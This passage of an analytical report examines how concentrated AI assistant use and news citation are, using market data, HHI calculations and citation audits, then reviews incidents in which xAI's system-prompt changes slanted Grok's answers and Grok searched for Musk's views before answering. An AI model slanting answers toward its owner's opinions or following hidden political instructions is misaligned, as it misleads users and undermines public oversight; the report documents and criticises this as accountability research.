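Researchers will find it hard to settle this with another such natural experiment. Television spread town by town, but a new assistant can reach most of a country in a day, leaving few places without it for comparison. Researchers might eventually be able to use differences in phones' default assistants as they used differences in Fox News's channel number. Randomised trials can already test how much an assistant's answers persuade people, though usually over much shorter periods than the years these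 channels had to influence viewers.

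## Market data: how many people depend on how few AI systems

The channels in the natural experiments seem to have moved more votes when they had large audiences with few other sources of news. Market data can show how close AI assistants are to having such audiences. Counts of visits, users and clicks are evidence of how much people rely on assistants, but they don't show whether anyone slanted an answer or believed it. Many of the figures come from analytics and marketing firms that sell advice on how to appear in search results and AI answers, and these firms count different things.

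### Shares of search and of chatbot use

Google still dominates search. In October 2026, Google sent 91.05 percent of the visits that websites received from search engines and Microsoft's Bing sent 4.8 percent, according to data from the analytics firm Statcounter in Searchlab's *Search engine market share statistics 2026* (2026). These shares give search an HHI of about 8,300, though they measure visits to websites rather than searches.

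Google now answers many searches with a summary written by its own AI, called an AI Overview. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) found these summaries on about 42 percent of the searches that its American participants made on desktop computers in early 2026. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) put the US figure above 43 percent. Searchlab cites a much lower number from the software company Semrush, 15.69 percent in November 2025, but Semrush counts search phrases, not searches, so its figure does not measure how often people see a summary. People seldom choose Google's AI Mode, which offers a conversation instead of the usual results page. It received only 0.34 percent of American searches in the first four months of 2026.

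Among chatbots, the leader is less dominant. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) gives Similarweb's estimates of worldwide visits to seven chatbots' websites in October 2026. ChatGPT had 56.6 percent, Google's Gemini 24.7, Anthropic's Claude 11.7, the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot 3.5, Elon Musk's Grok 1.9, Perplexity 0.8 and Microsoft's Copilot 0.7. Then

HHI = 56.6² + 24.7² + 11.7² + 3.5² + 1.9² + 0.8² + 0.7² ≈ 3,968.

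That is far above the old US threshold of 2,500 for a highly concentrated market. A year earlier, the same calculation gave about 5,580.

Estimates that count use in other ways put ChatGPT's market share between under half and over four-fifths. The highest is from the marketing agency Graphite, which adds app use to website visits (EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026). The lowest is from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, which counts individual users (Huang, *State of AI 2026*, 2026).

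| What the firm counts | Period | Where the figure appears | ChatGPT's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to seven chatbots' websites | October 2026 | Momentic | 56.6% |
| Sessions on six chatbots' websites and apps | September 2026 | EconoTimes | Over 81% |
| Unique users across websites and apps | March 2026 | Huang | Under 50% |
| Visits that chatbots sent to other websites | October 2026 | Searchlab | 51.58% |

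Website visits leave out most AI use, because 83 percent of it worldwide takes place in mobile apps, according to Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*. Counting sessions may overstate the importance of apps, however, since someone who returns to a website within half an hour is still on the same visit, while reopening an app may count as a new session. ChatGPT's users spend about 215 minutes a month with it, compared with 120 for Claude's users and 100 for Gemini's, so its share of use is larger than its share of users.

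Referrals, the visits that chatbots send to other websites, are a poor measure of how much people use each chatbot. ChatGPT had 76.85 percent of referrals in April 2026, according to Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026). By October it had barely half of all referrals, although visits to its own website had risen by 10 percent. The change may reflect how each chatbot displays links more than how many people use it. The choice of data also greatly affects measured concentration, since the HHI for April is about 6,070 using referrals and 3,840 using website visits.

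All these counts have gaps. Similarweb's seven chatbots leave out Meta AI, which Meta builds into its own apps, and large Chinese assistants such as Doubao. In the United States, Meta AI had overtaken Gemini, with 17.7 percent of daily app users to Gemini's 17.2 percent, according to Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026). Even so, chatbots are much more concentrated than the news markets Kennedy and Prat studied, where the HHI never exceeded roughly 1,500.

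### How many people use assistants for news

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT in September 2026, but most people who use chatbots do not use them for news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10 percent of people surveyed across 48 countries said they used chatbots for news each week, up from 7 percent in 2025. Only 1 percent called AI their main source of news.

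Young people were more likely to use chatbots for news (17 percent of the youngest age group, compared with 5 percent of the oldest). The gap was about as wide between people who were extremely interested in news (19 percent) and those who were not very interested (7 percent). Assistants have therefore mostly reached people who probably have other sources too. In Trombetta and Rossignoli's model, the people who are cheapest for an incumbent to keep uninformed are those who do not look for political news.

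Only 20 percent of people trusted news from chatbots, while 37 percent trusted most news most of the time. Among chatbot users, 44 percent trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17 percent of non-users. A survey like this cannot show whether using chatbots leads people to trust them or whether people use them because they already trust them.

People who got news from chatbots used them in several ways:

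| What they did | Share of people who used chatbots for news |
|---|---|
| Asked a follow-up question about a story | 42% |
| Got the latest news | 35% |
| Asked for a summary | 34% |
| Asked whether a news source was reliable | 33% |
| Made the news easier to understand | 30% |

Using AI to check sources was relatively popular in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free. Someone who controlled an assistant could do particular damage there by making it cast doubt on the remaining independent outlets.

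It is less clear whether people check what the assistant itself tells them. Across 27 countries, 9 percent of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4 percent of all respondents, or nearly half of those users, said they always or often clicked through to the original source. People may overstate such habits. When the Pew Research Center tracked 900 American adults in March 2025, they clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in only 1 percent of visits to pages with a summary, according to Searchlab. Answers also often have no source to click. Similarweb found citations for only about 6.8 percent of American ChatGPT prompts in May 2026, though many of the prompts without citations probably needed no source.

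### An attention share for assistants

Attention share, the average fraction of voters' news attention that goes to one source, puts these figures on the same scale as television and newspapers. Suppose the 10 percent of people who use assistants for news give them a quarter of their news attention. Everyone else gives them none, so the attention share of all assistants together is

0.10 × 0.25 = 2.5 percent.

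No survey has measured the one-quarter figure, but it is compatible with what people told the Reuters Institute. If the 1 percent who call AI their main source gave it 60 percent of their attention, and the other 9 percent gave it 20 percent, AI would get 24 percent of the two groups' combined attention, or 2.4 percent of all respondents' attention.

The next table repeats the calculation for heavier reliance, assuming that ChatGPT's share of news use equals its 56.6 percent share of website visits. The last column gives the share of voters who, in Prat's worst case, would have to be credulous for someone who controls every assistant to move 1 percent of the vote.

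| People who use assistants for news | Share of their news attention | Attention share of all assistants | ChatGPT's part | Credulous voters needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 2.5% | 1.4% | 78% |
| 30% | 25% | 7.5% | 4.2% | 26% |
| 30% | 50% | 15% | 8.5% | 13% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 14.2% | 8% |

All AI assistants together now have less than half the attention share that Facebook had in the United States in 2017. To match the BBC's share in Britain that year, they would need five times as many news users, each giving them twice as much attention. How soon that could happen depends on how one projects from a single year's growth. Use for news will reach 30 percent in about 2033 if it keeps rising by three points a year, or in a little over three years if it keeps rising by the same proportion.

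This measure probably misses much of an assistant's political influence. A person who asks ChatGPT which party's tax plan would suit her may not think of the answer as news, although it bears more directly on her vote than most news does. The survey also asked only about standalone chatbots, not AI summaries in search. Google generally doesn't show AI Overviews for breaking news, but the Reuters Institute found that it showed them in Britain for background questions about the Iran war. An assistant that tells someone which newspapers are reliable also affects how much attention she gives them or how much she believes them. Attention share treats all news time as equal, so a two-minute answer the night before an election counts for less than an hour of television months earlier.

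### Fewer visits to the outlets that do the reporting

Assistants may also affect the public's information by taking readers away from the outlets the assistants draw on. In the best test of this so far, Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome and had them install an extension that recorded their browsing for up to two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension also removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space.

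When Google produced a summary, people who could see it clicked on an average of 0.38 unpaid results per search, compared with 0.61 for people who could not. The summaries therefore reduced clicks by 38 percent. The two groups behaved alike on searches without a summary, which makes other explanations unlikely. The summaries did not lead people to search more often, so extra searches did not make up for the lost clicks. Since summaries appeared on 42 percent of searches, websites lost roughly ten visits for every hundred searches.

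*AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen) gives a later estimate of 39.8 percent. It also found that people who clicked through after seeing a summary stayed on the website no longer than others, so longer visits did not make up for the lost ones. People who saw summaries and people who didn't were about equally satisfied with their searches. People seem to have read the summaries because Google put them at the top of the page, not because they would have minded losing them.

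The experiment covered websites of all kinds, and Google shows fewer summaries for breaking news, so news outlets may have lost less. Data on news websites are less conclusive about the cause. The analytics company Chartbeat found that visits from Google Search to more than 2,500 news websites fell by 33 percent worldwide, and 38 percent in the United States, in the year to November 2025. The Nation's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media* (2026) notes that the researchers who cited this decline did not attribute it to AI alone. Use of news websites and apps had been falling since 2020, before Google introduced the summaries, as people moved to social media and video.

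Publishers cannot easily protect themselves by refusing to supply AI companies. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) compares publishers before and after they blocked AI companies' web crawlers and finds that blocking reduced their total traffic. One plausible reason is that assistants then mentioned them less often, so fewer people thought of visiting. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that publishers need distribution through chatbots more than an AI company needs any one publisher. He calls this imbalance the "real crisis" because it can push the price of licensing deals below what the journalism is worth (Abu-Fadel, *Arvind Narayanan says chatbots could become a 'truth oracle'*, 2026).

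The loss matters for plurality because assistants mostly rework what other people have found. If a town's only newspaper closes, an assistant asked about a corrupt building contract may have little to go on except the council's press releases. Rival assistants will have the same problem, so a user who compares three may get matching answers and wrongly take them as confirmation. In Besley and Prat's terms, the incumbent would also have one fewer outlet to silence. None of these studies shows that AI summaries have yet closed an outlet. But the share of people who pay for online news has stalled at 17 percent in the 20 countries with long-running data, so many outlets will struggle to replace lost advertising revenue with subscriptions.

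### One owner, several sources

Market shares for chatbots also exclude a controller's other information sources. Google runs the leading search engine, the second most visited chatbot (Gemini) and YouTube, which 34 percent of people in the 2026 survey used for news. Besides Meta AI, Meta owns Facebook, which 43 percent used for news, and Instagram, which 26 percent used. If a person watches news on YouTube, looks up the details on Google and asks Gemini to explain them, one company could change what she sees in all three seemingly separate sources. YouTube's videos come from many independent creators, so Google's control there is mostly over which videos people find.

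Musk's control is more personal. He bought the social network Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X, and his AI company xAI, which makes Grok, acquired X in 2025. He can therefore influence both what users read on X and Grok's answers about it. Grok's market share varies widely by measure. It had 15.2 percent of the chatbot app market in early 2026, according to data from the analytics company Apptopia reported by Fortune (2026), but only 1.9 percent of website visits in October.

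Links between AI companies and traditional news outlets are fewer and looser. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, which sells its own AI assistant, bought the Washington Post in 2013. Larry Ellison co-founded Oracle, which supplies OpenAI with computing power and took a stake in TikTok's American business in January 2026. His son David's company took over Paramount, the owner of CBS News, in 2025. Supplying OpenAI with computing power does not let Oracle edit ChatGPT's answers, and Larry and David Ellison are not a single controller. The main danger is that outlets may cover their owners' AI businesses less critically, which would weaken one of the ways the public could learn that an assistant was biased.

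### Pressures toward and away from concentration

Defaults favour companies that already have an audience. Similarweb found that AI Overviews, which users see without asking for them, kept spreading, while use of AI Mode levelled off and then declined. Google can also promote Gemini through Android phones, and its payments for default placement were central to the US antitrust case over search. But a default does not guarantee use. Microsoft puts Copilot in Windows, yet Apptopia found that the Copilot app lost 84 percent of its daily American users between March and July 2026, before Microsoft merged the app with the business version. When Agarwal and Sen redirected a third group to AI Mode for every search, many dropped out of the experiment or installed other extensions to avoid the redirect.

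Personal history may do more than defaults to keep users from switching assistants. An assistant that has stored details of a user's health problems, work and family can give better answers than a rival without them, and the advantage grows with every conversation. Someone who distrusts the assistant's politics might therefore keep using it. The market data don't measure this effect, but they do show that many people can still leave. After OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of War in early 2026, ChatGPT uninstalls in the United States rose to roughly 200 percent above their usual level in one week of March. Claude, whose maker had declined a deal with the department, had more daily downloads than ChatGPT for five days, according to Huang.

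The boycott was a response to a public decision, and users would get no such signal of a hidden slant. The boycott also did ChatGPT no lasting harm. ChatGPT's app reached a billion monthly users in May, and its share of website visits rose for the next four months.

The leading companies now compete more closely, but three of them still have most of the market. In February 2025 ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini together had 94.2 percent of visits to the seven websites, and in October 2026 ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude had 93 percent. ChatGPT's share fell from 76.5 to 56.6 percent over that period. It has stayed first worldwide even as companies have repeatedly overtaken each other with better models, but it doesn't lead in every country. Gemini narrowly led in Italy in September 2026, and DeepSeek led among these seven in China.

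Falling model prices make it easier for new companies to offer assistants. In October 2026 Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 at 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A small company can build a product on such a model without paying to train its own, so the number of brands grows, but the same companies still control the underlying models.

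Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, do more to limit control. DeepSeek publishes its models this way, and once someone has downloaded a copy, DeepSeek cannot change the copy's answers or withdraw it. Any slant from the original training stays in the copy unless someone removes it. Counts of visits to DeepSeek's website exclude people who use these copies elsewhere, so market data understate the use of open-weight models. The data also cannot show how many of those people ask about politics.

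Narayanan expects "virtually all" straightforward factual questions, such as who is running for office, to move to chatbots. He thinks chatbots could become a default source of facts, or "truth oracle", within a decade as they get better at searching the web and analysing data. A Pew survey cited in Abu-Fadel's article found that 10 percent of Americans already use them that way. Narayanan doesn't consider this future inevitable or necessarily desirable. He compares it to the rise of Wikipedia, which people once distrusted and many now treat as authoritative. But anyone can look up who changed a Wikipedia page and when, whereas an assistant's system prompt is usually hidden.

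## Audits of sources: which news outlets AI systems cite

An AI assistant answering a news question usually draws on a handful of outlets out of thousands. If assistants keep citing the same few, their users depend on fewer independent newsrooms than they may realise, and anyone who wants favourable coverage needs to capture fewer outlets. Researchers measure this concentration with citation audits, which test the reliance and control steps of the threat model. These audits count the sources an assistant shows, so they cannot establish whether readers believed the answer or why the assistant cited those sources.

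### How a citation audit works

An audit needs a set of questions, a record of the answers, a count of the sources they cite, and a baseline for comparison. *Revealed* (2026), from the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, describes a small audit. IPPR's researchers put 100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, collected more than 2,500 links, and compared the outlets cited with the most popular ones in Britain. Tobitt's *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (2026) reports that another AI model wrote the questions and that the researchers counted only links within the text of an answer.

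An audit's result depends on what it counts. The Guardian appeared in 58 percent of ChatGPT's answers but received only 27 percent of its links to news publishers, because most answers linked to several outlets. The result depends just as much on the baseline. An outlet with 20 percent of citations looks favoured if it gets 5 percent of the country's news traffic, but neglected if it gets 40 percent.

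### Citations and traffic in 77 countries

The widest comparison is Carragher and Carley's *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026). They used Wikipedia and its database, Wikidata, to match 9,761 news websites to their owners, then combined these records with Similarweb's traffic estimates to calculate an HHI for each of 77 countries. They treated all of a country's state-controlled outlets as having one owner.

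Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of owners, which is the number of equal-sized owners that would produce the same index. In the 42 countries with the best data, the median index was 1,715, or about 5.8 equal owners. A high index need not mean that someone has captured the press. The United Kingdom scored 1,877, higher than Turkey's 1,360, mostly because the BBC gets 40 percent of the British traffic in the data.

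Carragher and Carley took their citation data from Ahrefs, a marketing software company that records how five AI systems answer questions from Google's "People Also Ask" boxes. They divided the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of each system's citations by the HHI of visits to the same outlets. A ratio above 1 means the system's citations are more concentrated among a few outlets than readers' visits are.

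| System | Ratio by outlet | Ratio by owner | Countries where citations were more concentrated than traffic, by owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 1.79 | 47 of 53 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 1.33 | 42 of 54 |
| AI Overviews | 1.57 | 1.34 | 39 of 54 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 1.33 | 41 of 54 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 1.11 | 35 of 54 |

The ratios are medians across countries. In a country with an HHI of 1,715, a ratio of 1.34 would raise the index to about 2,300 and reduce the effective number of owners from 5.8 to 4.4. Ratios tended to be higher where ownership was more dispersed, so assistants may have the largest narrowing effect in the most plural markets. But part of that pattern is arithmetic, since the index has a maximum of 10,000 and cannot double if it is already above 5,000.

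Some of the extra concentration also arises because the source lists are short. Suppose two outlets have 60 and 40 percent of a country's readers, which gives an HHI of 5,200. An assistant that gives one link per answer, always to the more popular outlet, would score 10,000 even if popularity were its only criterion. Carragher and Carley accept that this may make some increase unavoidable.

*Web search in Latin America* (2026) uses a measure that copes better with short lists. Pick two answers at random, then one outlet at random from each. The measure is

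effective number of outlets = 1 / (probability that the two outlets are the same).

If two citations drawn at random name the same outlet one time in twenty, the effective number of outlets is 20. An assistant that cites only two outlets per answer can still score well if it cites different ones each time. Even by this measure, language models used less diverse news sources than search engines did. A smaller share of their news was also local.

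Results are less uniform in audits that cover all websites, not just news. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that AI Overviews drew on more distinct sites outside the 100,000 most popular than ordinary Google results did. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025), 37 percent of the sites appeared only in AI results. These findings do not contradict Carragher and Carley's, because an assistant can cite thousands of obscure sites once each and still take most of its news from a few outlets.

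### How far the systems agree

If all assistants favoured the same outlets, comparing two of them would be a weak check on either. Carragher and Carley ranked each country's outlets by traffic and by each system's citations, then measured how similar the rankings were, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. The median correlation between a system and traffic was 0.51. If two systems resembled each other only because both followed traffic, the correlation between them should be about

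0.51 × 0.51 ≈ 0.26.

The actual median was 0.65, so the systems seem to cite similar outlets for some reason beyond popularity. They may have been trained on similar text, they may rate outlets' reputations similarly, or the same publishers may have blocked all of them.

Two things may exaggerate the gap between 0.26 and 0.65. The systems answered questions from the same pool, which would make their sources more alike whatever their preferences. Traffic estimates are also imprecise, so the systems' correlation with true popularity may be higher than 0.51. But it would have to be about 0.81 for popularity to explain all the agreement between systems.

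An earlier study, *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025), found much less agreement. It analysed 24,069 conversations from the AI Search Arena, a website where people ask their own questions and compare answers from two models. The answers, from March to May 2025, contained 366,087 citations, 9 percent of them to news outlets.

| Company | Most-cited news outlet | Share of news citations that went to the top 20 outlets | News outlets cited at least once |
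|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reuters, 22.8% | 67.3% | 707 |
| Google | indiatimes.com, 4.3% | 31.9% | 881 |
| Perplexity | BBC, 3.2% | 28.5% | 1,430 |

The similarity between two companies' news citations ranged from 0.11 to 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.82 to 0.99 for models from the same company. The two studies are compatible because Yang's measure depends mostly on the most-cited outlets, while a ranking also counts the order of obscure ones. Two assistants might both cite Reuters more often than a local paper, yet one might cite Reuters fifteen times as often as the other does. A reader who compares assistants from different companies therefore gets some extra variety, though less than the number of assistants suggests.

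Yang also classified outlets by the politics of the people who shared their links on Twitter. Left-leaning outlets received 14.5 to 26.3 percent of each company's news citations, and right-leaning outlets received at most 1.2 percent. Nearly all the rest went to centrist outlets. Yang could not identify the cause. A single controller's political preference is an unlikely explanation, because the pattern appears at three competing companies and earlier audits found something similar in ordinary search engines.

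In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, neither the politics nor the quality of the outlets significantly affected which answer users preferred. Whoever controls an assistant might therefore lose few users by changing which outlets it cites, just as Sinclair lost few viewers when it changed local news. Most of the questions had little to do with politics, though, and people might care more about sources during an election.

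### A merger and a search feature

On 6 October 2026 Paramount Skydance bought Warner Bros. Discovery for more than $110 billion, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner. Twelve state attorneys general had challenged the deal. When two owners with market shares a and b merge, the HHI rises by

(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab.

Carragher and Carley estimate that the Paramount merger raises the concentration of US online news by 9.9 percent. In a market with a concentration index of 1,000, a merger of two owners with 7 percent of the market each would add 98 points, or nearly 10 percent.

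They then consider a scenario in which all unpaid search traffic passes through AI Overviews and readers divide among outlets in proportion to how often AI Overviews cites each one. In that scenario, the concentration index would rise by 33.3 percent in the US, about 3.4 times the effect of the merger, and by 26.3 percent in the median country.

This scenario assumes that readers follow citations, which is doubtful. Carragher and Carley say only data collected over time could test this assumption, but they cite an estimate that people click about one in twenty AI citation links. The outlets' shares of those visits may differ greatly from their shares of citations. Google also shows summaries on fewer than half of searches, so the scenario is closer to an extreme case than a forecast.

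The comparison also treats two different kinds of change as equivalent. The merger allows one owner to choose who runs both CBS News and CNN. If AI Overviews sent more readers to Reuters, nobody would gain authority over a newsroom. But Google would be an intermediary between many readers and every outlet, which an index of outlets' owners does not measure.

### State-controlled media

Carragher and Carley also tested whether AI systems favour state-controlled outlets. They found no clear preference in the Ahrefs data, which come mostly from questions in English. They then used the AI Search Arena, where about 40 percent of questions are in languages other than English, and selected cases where someone asked in a country's own language and the answer cited that country's outlets.

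In these cases, the systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.01 times as often as the outlets' share of traffic would predict, and commercial outlets with a similar share only 0.61 times as often. Carragher and Carley report the ratio of these two figures, 1.65, as the preference for state media. This preference arises mainly because the systems cited the commercial outlets much less than their traffic would predict.

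This result comes mostly from Russia and China. Of the sample's 2,961 citations from 16 countries, 1,037 are Russian and 689 are Chinese. The two countries also account for 391 of the 426 citations to state-controlled outlets in the ten countries that Carragher and Carley list separately. The apparently enormous preference in Romania is based on four citations, and the systems never cited a state-controlled outlet in the Hungarian sample. When each country counts equally, the preference is not statistically significant.

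The language of the question had a clearer effect. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations to Russian state media as questions in English did, and questions in Mandarin produced 2.5 times as many citations to Chinese state media. This may be mostly because a search in Russian finds pages in Russian, and the state controls many of the large outlets that publish them. Search results could therefore give these governments a second way to influence foreign assistants, besides the training data that Waight and colleagues studied.

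### The missing BBC

In IPPR's audit, ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC, Britain's most widely used news source. Google's AI Overviews cited it in 52.5 percent of answers and Perplexity in 36 percent. The audit was small, and Google produced an overview for only 61 of the 100 questions, so its 52.5 percent represents 32 answers. But chance is unlikely to explain why two of the four systems never cited the BBC.

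The BBC's own decisions seem to explain much of this. It blocks AI companies' crawlers, and an OpenAI spokesperson quoted in City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* said the company respects that choice. Perplexity kept citing the BBC despite the block, and the BBC had threatened to sue it. Perplexity replied that it respects such blocks but also works with other companies' crawlers. Google let publishers withdraw from Gemini without losing their place in Google Search, but at the time it did not let them do the same with AI Overviews.

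In *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, the media researcher Rasmus Kleis Nielsen used IPPR's figures to compare AI systems with older ways of finding news. He calculated an HHI for each of the four systems from its ten most-cited news brands. All four were far more concentrated than any of the ways British people reached online news in 2017, including search engines, social media and going directly to a news site. The BBC alone, with 41 percent of news links in AI Overviews, adds 41² = 1,681 points to that system's HHI.

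Nielsen points out that the 2017 and 2026 data are not directly comparable. Most of the 2017 data come from tracking what people read, whereas the 2026 data come from 100 invented questions. Real users ask about a much wider range of subjects, which would probably spread citations across more outlets. By contrast, the shares of OpenAI's top 20 outlets in Yang's data give an HHI of only about 800, but those data combine users from many countries, which makes any one country's outlets look less dominant.

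### Licences and sister companies

Some citation patterns could reflect the commercial interests of the companies that run assistants. The Guardian licenses its journalism to OpenAI and was ChatGPT's top source in Britain. It was also Gemini's top source, which the OpenAI deal cannot explain.

Larger datasets show a similar association. *OpenAI-licensed publishers got 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, study finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes two marketing firms' analysis of 129.3 million citations. News pages from publishers with OpenAI licences received an average of 10.2 ChatGPT citations each, compared with 6.9 for pages from other publishers. OpenAI may have signed deals with publishers that ChatGPT would have cited often anyway. Publishers with licences from Google or Perplexity had no comparable advantage on those companies' systems.

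A German study, *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, comes closer to separating the effect of a licence from that of an outlet's reputation. It compares ChatGPT's website with its API, which other software uses to send questions to OpenAI's models. The Decoder reports that welt.de and bild.de made up about 13 percent of references on the website and 2 percent through the API. Both belong to Axel Springer, which has a licensing deal with OpenAI. The outlets' reputations were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the product. The cause could be the licence or a different search system, and OpenAI has not explained it.

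The clearest signs of a company favouring its own sites come from China. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) put the same questions about products, technology, news and opinion to ten AI search services. They compared how often each Chinese service cited its parent company's sites with how often the other services cited those sites.

| Service and parent company | Share of citations to the parent's sites | Compared with other services |
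|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 24.4% | 13.7 times as high |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 25.9% | 13.5 times as high |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 14.2% | 6.3 times as high |

This comparison is better than one with traffic because it shows how other assistants treat the same sites, but it does not prove that anyone at Baidu decided to promote Baidu. A company can usually search its own sites more easily than its rivals can, so engineers might produce the same pattern by using the data that was easiest to get. In either case, readers would get a quarter of their sources from one company.

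### Why concentrated citation is not yet control

Controlling what people learn from AI systems requires the ability to choose sources, or what an answer takes from them, to serve a purpose. None of these audits shows anyone doing that for political ends. The Guardian cannot make ChatGPT cite it more and does not take editorial instructions from OpenAI. A controller's instructions, publishers' blocks, licences, or a search system that ranks well-known outlets first could each concentrate citations in a few outlets and produce much the same counts.

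The counts themselves are also uncertain. Ahrefs does not publish its questions, which lean toward English and the United States. Carragher and Carley could identify owners for only 28.8 percent of news websites, though these sites received 70.1 percent of the traffic. Ownership also tended to look more concentrated in countries where their data had poorer coverage.

A controller could also slant answers without changing the citations. For example, an assistant might link to a BBC report on a scandal but leave out the name of the minister involved. Many answers also have no citations to count. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, asked four companies' models about Canadian news stories with web search turned off. When the models knew something about a story that predated the end of their training, 92 percent of the answers named no source. With web search on, 52 percent of answers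 linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28 percent named a Canadian source in the text.

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that few of the 25 sites AI search engines cited most were news outlets, while government websites received 33 percent of the citations to those 25. A government could therefore affect some answers by rewriting its own web pages, without controlling any newspapers.

Concentration makes capture more attractive. Reuters, the Associated Press, the Financial Times, Axios and Time supplied more than half of the news citations from OpenAI's models in Yang's data. The ruler in Besley and Prat's model has to silence every outlet. If most people relied on an assistant that rarely cited outlets other than these five, silencing the five might be nearly enough. But an assistant that searches the web for a scandal may find the one small outlet that reported it, and no audit has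 tested how often that happens.

The company that runs an assistant is in a stronger position than any outlet because it can quickly change which sources the assistant cites. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reported in August that Reddit's share of citations had dropped within days. In November, Crowe's *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* (2026) described falls of up to 90 percent in ChatGPT's citations to major publishers whose Google rankings held steady. Neither change shows a political motive, and either could be a side effect of a technical update. A change would be stronger evidence of control if it affected only one company's assistant, favoured the interests of that company or its owner, and had no plausible technical cause. Auditors could detect such a change only if they had been asking the same questions before it happened.

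## Audits and incidents: who has changed what AI systems say

Audits of an assistant's answers, and of the instructions behind them, can sometimes show whether anyone deliberately changed what it tells people, which citation counts cannot. They test the control step of the threat model, that is, whether controllers have used their position and whether anyone stopped them. Many of the best-documented cases involve Grok, partly because its owner, Elon Musk, publicly complains about its answers.

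### Musk and Grok

On 14 May 2025 Grok began telling users of X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they asked about something else. Users noticed, and the answers continued for several hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. Musk's company xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI did not say what happened to the staff responsible. The Decoder (2025) reported that the company had given a similar explanation for an incident in February. After the May incident, xAI promised stricter reviews and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

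The next changes followed Musk's complaints. In June, Grok told a user that violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By early July, Grok's prompt included instructions to assume that some information from the media was biased (Fortune, 2025) and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims.

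The New York Times then tested the effect of the new prompts by putting 41 political questions from a University of Chicago research group to Grok under the different system prompts xAI had used. Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 under the May prompt, but named the left under the 6 July prompt. By 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes. A business version of Grok without these instructions gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini (The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*).

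This is good evidence that the prompts caused much of the slant. It also shows that prompts are imprecise, since Musk presumably did not want a third of the answers to move left. He could get a single answer changed more reliably. When Grok said misinformation was the greatest threat to Western civilization, he said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates, one of his own concerns (Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself*, 2025).

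Soon after the July changes, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, thinks Grok's instructions and the material it draws on both probably contributed. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said a software update late on 7 July had accidentally restored old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours.

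The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that one sentence xAI blamed in that account, which told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, was missing from the prompts the company had published. xAI updated the public collection by hand, so the omission may have been an oversight. But published prompts are a weak safeguard if outsiders cannot confirm that they are complete and that the assistant is using them.

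### Looking up the owner's opinion

Days later, users found that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked for a one-word answer on which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". Another user's Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ignored the one-word limit and wrote a long comparison of both sides. TechCrunch saw similar searches for questions about immigration and abortion but none for innocuous topics, according to Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*.

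The system prompt did not mention Musk. Willison guessed that when a user asked for the model's opinion, it treated Musk's as relevant because he owned xAI. xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later and added an instruction that answers must not come from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

If that explanation is right, an assistant can come to favour its owner even if nobody told it to. Users caught this case because Grok displayed its searches and part of its reasoning. If the model had learned Musk's opinions in training, it could have answered without searching, and users would have seen only the answer.

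### Maduro's capture and the 2026 midterms

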